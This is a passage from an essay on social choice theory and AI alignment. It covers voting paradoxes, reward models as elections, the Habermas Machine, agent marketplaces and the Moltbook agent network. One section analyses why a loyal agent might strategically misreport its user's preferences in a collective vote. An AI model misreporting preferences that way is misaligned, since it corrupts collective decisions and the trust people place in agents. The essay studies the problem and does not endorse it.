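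Park, housing and road do not fit on a line like this, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last, and in the cycle every option is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2025) suggests checking this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. There is some evidence that discussion can bring preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern. Agents that vote on fixed rankings would lose this benefit because they would skip the discussion.

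Another way out is to use more information than rankings, which don't show how much people care. Arrow left this out because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels escapes the theorem only if the measurements can be compared between people. Joan's agent might know that she cares twice as much about the park as about her parking space, but nobody can tell from that whether she cares more about the park than Owen does about housing.

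Grades are a more modest kind of extra information. Suppose Joan grades the park excellent, housing good and the road poor. Owen grades housing excellent, the road acceptable and the park poor. Ines grades the road excellent, the park acceptable and housing poor. If the town picks the option with the highest middle grade, housing wins with "good", since the other two get "acceptable". This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But if Joan grades more strictly and calls housing only "acceptable", all three options tie, even though her ranking is the same. The method depends on people meaning the same thing by "good", and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies if their standards may differ widely. Agents running on one base model might share a standard, but the model's developer would then have helped set it.

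The town could also give up the full ranking, since it only has to choose one project. But Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar impossibility applies to rules that only pick a winner. A milder step is to let ties be inconsistent, so that the park ties with housing and housing ties with the road, while the park still ranks above the road. Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members can impose any preference they all share and can each veto any preference they oppose. If the oligarchy is the whole town, nobody dominates, but the park, housing and road all tie because residents disagree about every pair.

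Conitzer and colleagues' general conclusion is that a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening independence. Many rules do this, but they can disagree. In their example, given here with the town's options in place of letters, 23 people vote:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Housing | Road |
| 4 | Park | Road | Housing |
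| 9 | Housing | Road | Park |
| 4 | Road | Park | Housing |
| 2 | Road | Housing | Park |

Three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from the same votes. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so the road wins with 25 points, against 24 for housing and 20 for the park. Instant runoff eliminates the road, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its supporters' votes to their second choices. The park then beats housing by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, so it ignores the narrowest one, the park's victory over housing, and housing wins. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common statements for divided groups, also needs a voting rule to choose among its drafts.

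A lottery avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat them on average in majority comparisons. With three users, each project gets a probability of one third. With the 23 voters, housing gets 7/11, the park 3/11 and the road, the Borda winner, only 1/11. If one option beats all the others, it is always chosen. But when there is a cycle, a majority would have preferred another project whichever one the lottery picks, and the town has to live with the result for decades. This matters less for a chatbot that answers the same contested question thousands of times, because it can give different answers at different times.

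### Why a loyal agent might misreport

So far every agent has voted truthfully. In the earlier agenda, the town votes first on park against housing and then on the winner against the road. If all three agents vote truthfully, the road wins, which is Joan's last choice. But if Joan's agent misreports her preference and votes for housing in the first round, housing wins that round and then beats the road, and Joan gets her second choice.

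Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that better design can't remove this problem in general. If a rule picks a single winner without a lottery, accepts every combination of rankings, and has at least three options that could win, depending on the votes, then either one person always decides the result or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the temptation with a Borda count that gives four points for first place, down to one for last. One voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 and A wins. The other two could retaliate by moving A to the bottom. A would then fall to 6, and B and C would tie for first with 9 each, even though all three voters prefer both A and B to C.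 When people complained that voters could manipulate his rule, Borda is said to have replied that it was meant for honest people.

This is a problem for the inheritance claim because two of the claim's conditions can conflict. A loyal agent may have a reason to misreport its user's ranking, but if many agents do so, the result no longer reflects what people want. A provider could build agents that always vote truthfully, but they would sometimes get their users worse results than agents willing to misreport. Some users would still want a truthful agent, and for them, voting truthfully would be loyal.

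Conitzer and colleagues point out that voters have less incentive to manipulate the result when they don't know how others will vote, but that nobody can guarantee they won't know. Capable agents would probably be better than people at predicting other votes and finding a useful lie.

Some rules remove the temptation to misreport in special cases. Suppose three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and each wants the final rating to be as close as possible to her own. One thinks it deserves 3 and the other two give it 6, so the average is 5. The first can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0. If the rule uses the median instead, the result stays at 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, and nobody can gain by misreporting. This works because ratings lie on a line and each person has one favourite point on it, which is not true of parks, houses and roads. For such choices, the town could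 draw one ballot at random and follow it. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, but someone whose views hardly anyone shares might make the whole decision.

### Adding up utilities

John Harsanyi, another economist, found a more encouraging result in 1955 by starting from richer preferences. Suppose each user can rank gambles as well as outcomes, for example a 30% chance of the park and otherwise the road. If she does so consistently enough, a utility function U describes her choices, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose too that the collective's preferences are equally consistent, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that whenever all the users are indifferent between two gambles, the collective is as well. According to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the collective's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the users' utilities, apart from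 a constant that affects no choice:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

The collective is indifferent whenever all the users are, so W can depend only on the users' utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each user the average of her utilities for those outcomes, and its W must likewise be the average of theirs. The same holds for gambles with other odds, using averages weighted by those odds, so W must be a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with or without an added constant. If the collective also prefers anything that benefits someone and harms nobody, every weight can be positive.

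But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so two collectives can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions and still choose differently. Suppose option X gives two users utilities of 10 and 0, and option Y gives them 0 and 6. A collective that weights the users equally scores X at 10 and Y at 6, so it chooses X. A collective that gives the second user twice the weight still scores X at 10 but scores Y at 12, so it chooses Y.

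The agents can't settle the weights by studying their users more closely, because utilities of this kind have no natural unit. Doubling all the second user's numbers changes none of her choices, but it has the same effect on the total as doubling her weight. Someone therefore has to choose the weights in Harsanyi's sum openly, whereas in the market how much each user counted depended partly on wealth.

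Harsanyi also had an argument for equal weights. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) describes it as a choice by someone equally likely to be any person in society. If she maximises her expected utility, she will favour the highest average, and so the highest total. But she already needs a common scale to tell whether being the first user with 10 is better than being the second with 6. Neuman notes that conclusions from such thought experiments depend on what they assume about risk and comparing people.

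### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people disagree about them, they may all prefer the same act for opposed reasons, a problem that the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity.

Suppose that Joan now runs a shop and would like more traffic on her street, while her neighbour Owen would like less. Joan thinks there is an 80% chance that the new road will bring traffic to the street. Owen thinks there is an 80% chance that it will take traffic away. Whoever gets the result they hoped for gains 10 and the other loses 14. Each of them therefore expects to gain

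0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 14 = 5.2

and both agents vote for the road. Yet whatever happens to the traffic, one of them gains 10 and the other loses 14. If their utilities count equally, the road is certain to do more harm than good. They agree on it only because they disagree both about the facts and about what would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out.

If their agents compared evidence before voting, and both users came to think the chances were even, each user would expect to lose 2 and both agents would vote against the road. So a perfect record of what each user wants, given what she believes, is not enough.

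Agreement for opposed reasons makes the Pareto condition, which may look like the safest of Arrow's five, harder to defend when the collective faces uncertain choices. Once people differ in both beliefs and values, a collective that respects every unanimous preference and also maximises expected utility must, in general, adopt one person's outlook. Still, it can be fine for people to act on different beliefs. Two people who bet against each other on a horse race also agree for opposed reasons, and few would want to stop them.

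### The vote already in the base model

A personal agent may have learned its user's preferences perfectly, but its base model probably learned how to behave from other people's ratings. The raters usually compare answers in pairs. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and use the scores it gives answers to guide training. Halpern and colleagues show that when raters disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to holding an election under a rule that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

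For each answer y, let Borda(y) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the best-fitting scores satisfy

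Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward. As in the town's vote, the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Critics object that this rewards blandness. If developers first replace each set of conflicting labels with the majority's choice, as some do, the method instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in majority comparisons.

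Near-duplicate options can also affect the result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, with 52% for the Chinese one and 48% for the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins if the group counts only first choices. The Borda count is vulnerable to duplicates in a different way. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so an answer's score can depend on how many paraphrases of it and of its rivals are in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones, but someone still has to define when two answers count as similar.

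In practice, one set of parameters produces the scores for all answers, so improving the fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can violate even the Pareto condition, so that the reward model scores one answer higher even though every rater prefers the other. The proof shows that such cases exist for a simplified, linear type of reward model, but not how often they occur. Later work extends the proof to richer models.

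The comparisons also leave out how much people care. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two bitterly opposed camps. With one comparison from each rater, the data look the same in both cases. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each rater would be enough to tell the cases apart.

Halpern and colleagues also report how large the loss can get, measured as the ratio between the highest average utility that any policy could achieve and the average that the trained model delivers. Let η measure how reliably raters choose the answer they like more. For large η, standard training pushed to its limit has a worst-case loss of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η². No rule that receives one comparison from each rater can guarantee a loss below about η/2, and maximal lotteries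 achieve that bound. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable because someone who almost always picks her favourite reveals very little about how strongly she prefers it.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose testing the finished system directly. They treat it as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is a request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of the people it affects, and Y is the output. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses, with education authorities, parents' associations and universities as the interested parties. One can then check how often the system violates conditions from social choice theory. Under the participation condition, for example, nobody should get a worse result by stating her preferences than by keeping quiet. Another test compares the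 output with what the system would have produced had it ignored everyone. If the people affected would all have preferred that, consulting them made things worse.

Bachmann and colleagues are careful not to claim too much for such tests. A system that ignores everyone treats everyone equally, and an outcome can meet the Pareto condition while being ideal for one person and terrible for everybody else. It also isn't obvious that everyone should count equally, since some people have more at stake. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to settle the weights as well.

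They also consider a series of decisions in a town where 51% of residents agree on everything. Even with no voting cycles and no misreported preferences, the agents of that 51% can win every majority vote, leaving the other 49% with no influence. A proportional rule would give that 49% influence over roughly 49% of the decisions.

### Whether the theorems refute the inheritance claim

The theorems show that someone would still have to decide what a powerful AI should value, although part of the claim's appeal was avoiding that decision. Depending on the rule, the 23 voters can get a park, housing or a road from the same votes, and Harsanyi's two users can get X or Y from the same utilities. The agents' loyalty to their users doesn't determine which rule to use. The agents could vote on the rule, but they would need a rule for that vote too. In practice the regress can stop if nearly everyone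 accepts some procedure, as people often do with a constitution.

The theorems are compatible with a collective of agents that reflects what people value. Arrow's conditions apply equally to parliaments and town meetings, so anyone who thinks those can express human values has no reason, from Arrow's theorem alone, to think an assembly of agents can't. When one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, many voting rules will choose it. A town that picks a rule for good reasons, such as protecting minorities or finding compromises, has made a moral choice that its residents can inspect and change.

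Even a well-chosen rule may miss values if it uses only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a proposal to take some money from Peter, who is rich, and give it to Paul, who is poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, they would take the same positions on the transfer. A rule based only on who prefers what must therefore treat the two cases alike. The men's agents may have information about which of them is poor, but their votes don't include it. Neuman makes a related point about majorities, which may strongly support a discriminatory policy without making it just. He treats preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not as the final standard.

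The recent work therefore supports a weaker claim, that a collective can be responsive to people if they choose its rules well and can check the results. Halpern and colleagues treat aggregation as a series of design choices that carry moral assumptions. Bachmann and colleagues say that meaningful control requires a democratic process, though such a process doesn't guarantee good outcomes. Conitzer and colleagues also consider letting groups with different values build separate AI systems. They worry that these systems would conflict when they interact, and suggest that it may be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, if possible. The same concern applies to a society of personal agents, which would have about as many competing goals as users.

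## Drafting a common statement from models of each person

In the town's assembly, the agents voted on options someone else had written. People who disagree about a policy may want something that isn't on the list, such as a compromise nobody has written yet. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind to draft such compromises. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system resembles a small society of personal agents because it models each participant separately and has the models vote.

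### How the machine reaches a statement

A group of about five people receives a question on British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. A language model trained on earlier discussions then writes 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, much smaller model uses each person's opinion separately to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system counts these predicted rankings as ballots in an election and shows the group the winning statement. It repeats this process several times to give people a few statements to choose from.

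The people then rank the statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and people rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to one another.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method. It compares options by the chains of majority victories leading from one to another, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. In the town's vote with 23 voters, housing beat the road with 13 votes and the road beat the park with 15, so the chain from housing to the park has a strength of 13. The park beat housing directly, but with only 12 votes, so housing wins. The method gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Arrow's theorem requires of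 any ranked voting rule that meets its other conditions. But near-duplicate options don't split the vote the way the two floors of the Chinese restaurant did, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates.

### What the trials found

The trials involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to write statements, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs in a trial with no round of critiques. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, and participants favoured longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative,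 but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In the three main trials, with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put work into it, so a further trial included revised statements from a version of the machine that hadn't received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements based on critiques higher. This may be the paper's most useful result for the inheritance claim, because it shows that the output depended on what people contributed and that they thought it improved.

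Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one trial, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, they did not become less divided. But groups whose human mediator had beaten the AI converged in much the same way, which suggests that private mediation of any kind might have this effect.

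After the critiques, the statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Tessler and colleagues measured this by placing each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Yet people's own positions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

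### What a popular statement leaves unknown

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences, while other systems ask for them. Every predicted ballot counts equally, but some may be less accurate than others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by the machine's makers, warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings during the discussion so they can correct them.

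Other critics question how much people's approval shows. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, which summarises their reply in *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices behind its ranking method and training. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports an objection from Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. The machine's makers can partly answer this objection, since a statement can also record that the group agrees on one thing and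 disagrees on another.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the 2024 result underdetermined. People may endorse a statement because they have worked through one another's reasons, or because the machine has found wording that all of them can live with. Flechtner proposes telling these apart with a measure from research on citizens' assemblies. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks some policies, and for every pair of participants i and j one computes the gap

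|ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

where C is a person's ratings of the considerations, P is her ranking of the policies, and ρ is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The smaller the average gap, the higher the group's score. Two people who see the considerations in opposite ways and want opposite policies have a small gap, because their disagreement makes sense. Joan and Owen, who both voted for the road because they made opposite predictions about traffic, would have a large one. Tessler and colleagues did record people's positions before and after the discussion, but those records can't show whether people came to agree for reasons they shared.

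Flechtner also reports on 1,320 discussions in which language models replaced the participants entirely, with five agents at a time discussing topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The agents argued about as politely and thoroughly as people do, but their initial views were only about a third as far apart as those of the human participants. Even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their score rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. In a small pilot, agents given value profiles drawn from real participants' answers started further apart than people do, but their score still didn't improve. These results are a reason to keep people in the process, but they don't show that the Habermas Machine failed, because people wrote its opinions and critiques.

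The simulated election may also not help in every setting. The machine's makers found that it contributed more than any other part to people's endorsement of the statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a similar election with a small open model and found no clear improvement as the number of candidate statements rose from 1 to 50. But language models scored those statements, which is weaker evidence than votes by the people concerned.

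### A few statements instead of one

Five people can often find a statement they all accept, but the makers of the Habermas Machine worry that a thousand people would all endorse only short, bland ones. They suggest splitting the thousand into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements ten at a time, so that people can inspect the result at every level.

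Another response is to choose a short list of statements that represents the whole population proportionally, instead of a single statement. Fish and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name generative social choice. The list can include any statement that someone could write. A language model has to write new candidate statements and predict how much each person would agree with them, while people do both jobs in an ordinary election.

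Suppose 100 residents are to get five statements, each representing 20 people. Suppose also that the model can find, among all possible statements, the one whose 20th-highest rating is highest. The 20 residents who rate it highest are assigned that statement and leave the pool. The model then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement. This procedure guarantees that no 20 residents would all rate some other statement at least, say, 4 out of 5 while all rating their assigned statements below 4.

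To see why, take any 20 people who all rate some statement at 4 or more, and consider the first of them to leave the pool. All 20 were still in the pool when the model chose the statement that person left with, so it could have chosen the one they all rate at 4 or more. The statement it did choose must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 4, so the person who left with it rates it at 4 or more.

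The guarantee protects minorities of a fifth or more if their members agree with each other, but it offers nothing to a group of 19. It also treats one person's rating of 4 as equal to another's, the same problem the town had when it tried grades. Finally, it assumes that the model's predictions are right. Flechtner doubts that they are on contested topics, though the evidence comes from models answering surveys and debating one another, not predicting one person's ratings from an opinion she has written.

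### Present, considered or idealised preferences

The designers of any such system must also decide when to ask people what they want. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. Agents that had recorded their users' views beforehand would have represented those earlier views faithfully, and the collective might have reached the opposite decision.

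There is a good case for using people's later views, since by then they had considered what others thought. But the assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. The shift could also reflect a slant in the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues found no link between the way the statements leaned and the way people moved, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small effect.

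If an hour's discussion improves people's views, a longer and better-informed one should improve them further. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea to its limit in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Suppose a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves him better than obeying him. Yudkowsky likewise wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would then act on those wishes where they coincide.

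People's wishes may not coincide, because two people who learn the same facts can still care about different things, and one person may end up with different convictions depending on which arguments she meets first. Yudkowsky proposes acting only where agreement is strong. That could leave a great deal undecided, and settling the rest would require an aggregation rule, with all the difficulties of the town's assembly. The citizens' assembly provides a little evidence on both sides, though its three one-hour sessions were very far from what Yudkowsky had in mind. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of the nine questions but didn't move at all on Brexit.

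The other common objection to extrapolating people's views is that nobody has authorised the result. A woman who reads a draft by the Habermas Machine can say that it isn't what she thinks. But if a machine predicts what she would think after a thousand years of reflection, her disagreement doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because the extrapolation was meant to correct her current views. Yudkowsky has discussed letting somebody look at the outcome and veto it, but one person's decision not to veto it wouldn't mean that everyone had consented. Defenders of idealisation can reply that present views contain grave errors, and that a machine which had enforced the views of a slave-owning society would have preserved slavery. This is a strong reason to let people change their minds, but a weaker reason to act on changes they haven't made.

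### Whether preferences can carry values

Asking at the right time may not help if preferences are the wrong thing to ask for. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ranking records what someone chooses but not why. If a man puts his career before his relationships, the ranking looks the same whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. If someone who wants real connection with friends scrolls through a feed for hours, the platform records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors eventually see quarterly revenue. Each level responds accurately to the number it receives, but none of these numbers shows that the person wanted connection.

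Edelman and colleagues also think that rankings make moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks it below, the rankings contain no reasons that either group could examine. Writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve this. An AI told to "be helpful" may give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the instruction doesn't determine which.

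They propose thick models of value, which specify what kind of thing can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews asked what people would focus on when choosing their words, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, because people asked for preferences would split over which advice to give, and people asked for principles might offer slogans. On this approach, a value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else. Such models can also represent one value as an improvement on others. For instance, respect for the listener can explain when honesty should give way to tact.

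An economist could reply that this criticizes a crude version of preferences. Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about weighted sums, also held that what is good for a person depends ultimately on her own preferences, but he meant the ones she would have if she were informed and thinking carefully. Edelman and colleagues know of such refinements and object that someone has to decide what counts as informed or careful, which brings in values from outside. That is true, but it's at least as true of thick models. If a woman says "abolish the police" and an interviewer treats this as a slogan and asks for the value behind it, she may answer that abolishing the police is what she cares about. A system that accepts only certain kinds of statement as values can overrule her before she has voted, while one that counts her preferences, however thin, at least lets her decide. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge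 that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

The Habermas Machine suggests that a system can use both reasons and preferences. People give it reasons, which the drafting model can use to find a position that none of them had thought of. The election then uses only rankings. People give reasons again in their critiques, and they have the final say by ranking real statements. Reasons are probably more useful for writing a good draft, and preferences for deciding whether to accept it.

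### When nobody checks the draft

This arrangement tolerates a fair amount of error. If the machine wrongly predicts what a participant wants, she sees a worse selection of statements, but she can still criticise and vote against them. Because people can correct the result, it is easier to represent each person faithfully and to combine their views coherently. But they can't choose a statement the machine never drafts, and Tessler and colleagues included nothing to ensure that the candidates covered the group's range of views.

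*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a successor that doesn't require people to be present. A personal agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and joins public deliberations on its own initiative. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a common statement, and ranks the statements that other agents propose. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick a winner, and recalculates it whenever anything changes. Users can edit everything their agents have written, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

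The agents' opinions were more alike when they wrote from their notes alone than when they first interviewed their users on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 from notes alone and 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the base model's view instead of the user's. If so, agreement among the agents would be weak evidence that their users agree.

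They also compared ten ways of producing the final statement. Language models, working from the agents' notes and opinions, judged the platform's own method the most representative. If an agent had misunderstood its user, these judges would have repeated the mistake. Only the users could have noticed, and just eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one.

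## How well agents have stood in for their owners: a marketplace and a social network

Habermolt's agents only wrote and ranked statements. In the winter of 2025–26, people gave agents two freer tasks: trading their owners' belongings and posting on a public social network. In principle, nobody had to approve each step in either task. Both cases bear on the first two conditions of the inheritance claim, that agents represent people faithfully and that everyone affected has an agent of comparable ability.

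Suppose a user sends her agent to buy a bicycle. It may buy one that is too big because she never said how tall she is. It may take the first offer because its base model tends to do that. Even with a complete description of what she wants, it may pay too much because the seller's agent haggles better. Telling the agent more about herself would help it choose the right size, but might not get her a better price.

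### How the market worked

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let copies of its AI model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding what their agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent.

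The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel. Software gave them turns at random, and they could not consult their users once trading began. They listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. The employees then met to hand everything over. They were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

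Much about this market made the agents' job easy. The traders were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they were dealing with colleagues they would soon meet, using money the company had supplied. Nobody had much reason to plant false information for other people's agents to read. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants selected themselves and that it didn't make the market especially competitive. People who distrust AI probably stayed away, and they might have been harder to interview or please. A bad deal cost only a few dollars, so the users' satisfaction is poor evidence of how people would feel if an agent signed a bad lease for them.

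### What a weaker agent lost

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, but participants didn't learn which run that was until they had answered a survey about all four.

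In the clearest comparison, 44 items sold through an Opus agent in one mixed run and a Haiku agent in the other. Opus, the stronger model, got $3.64 more per item on average. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Opus buyers paid an estimated $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same item. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

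When the stronger agent gets its seller a higher price for the same bicycle, the buyer pays the difference, so this part of its advantage only moves money between users. Even if both agents are perfectly loyal, the second condition fails, because one user's wishes count for less in the deal than the other's.

Anthropic has rather thin evidence for its conclusion that the people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Because the company assigned the models at random, 28 of the people who answered the survey had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. When they ranked the goods they had bought and sold in each run, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The survey is therefore consistent with nobody having noticed, but also with a fair number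 having noticed.

The fairness ratings have a different weakness. People rated deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. An average near the middle can mean that everyone thought the deals were fair, or that ratings of "unfair to the buyer" and "unfair to the seller" cancelled out.

Still, these participants had better information than most users will have. They could compare four versions of their own week of trading, while an ordinary user sees only the deal her agent made. If she can't tell that another agent would have got her $65 for the bike, she has no reason to switch. Krier's hope that competition will weed out bad agents depends on people switching. Similarly, a government that handed out vouchers for agents could give poor people weak agents without hearing many complaints.

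Users' instructions about bargaining seem to have mattered less than the model. One participant asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices those sellers had given in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no reliable effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices or on what buyers paid. Users in this market influenced prices mainly by specifying the prices they wanted. A modest effect of instructions could easily go undetected among 69 people, though, and Anthropic mentions other research in which users' prompting strategies did affect their agents' performance.

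### Who was behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people are supposed only to watch. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an agent remember past conversations, use files on its user's computer and wake at set times to act. Researchers who study Moltbook call this user the agent's owner. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion about lobsters and declared humanity obsolete, and Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity." Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

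Far fewer people than agents were involved. The security company Wiz found that the site had left its whole database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, but few owners had close to that many. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. In the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), a study of coordinated activity on the site, the founder's account on X (formerly Twitter) is linked to 2,328 agents, and no other account is linked to more than four.

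Most registered agents also never posted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found posts from only 20,894 agents on 2 February, when the site claimed about 1.6 million. The typical owner may have had just one or two agents that posted.

Nothing on Moltbook prevented Sybil attacks, which also threaten Krier's coalitions of residents. Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened.

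People could also write posts themselves and publish them under an agent's name. To estimate how common human involvement was, Ning Li used the schedule on which OpenClaw agents wake up. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post in bursts. He measured this for each account with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

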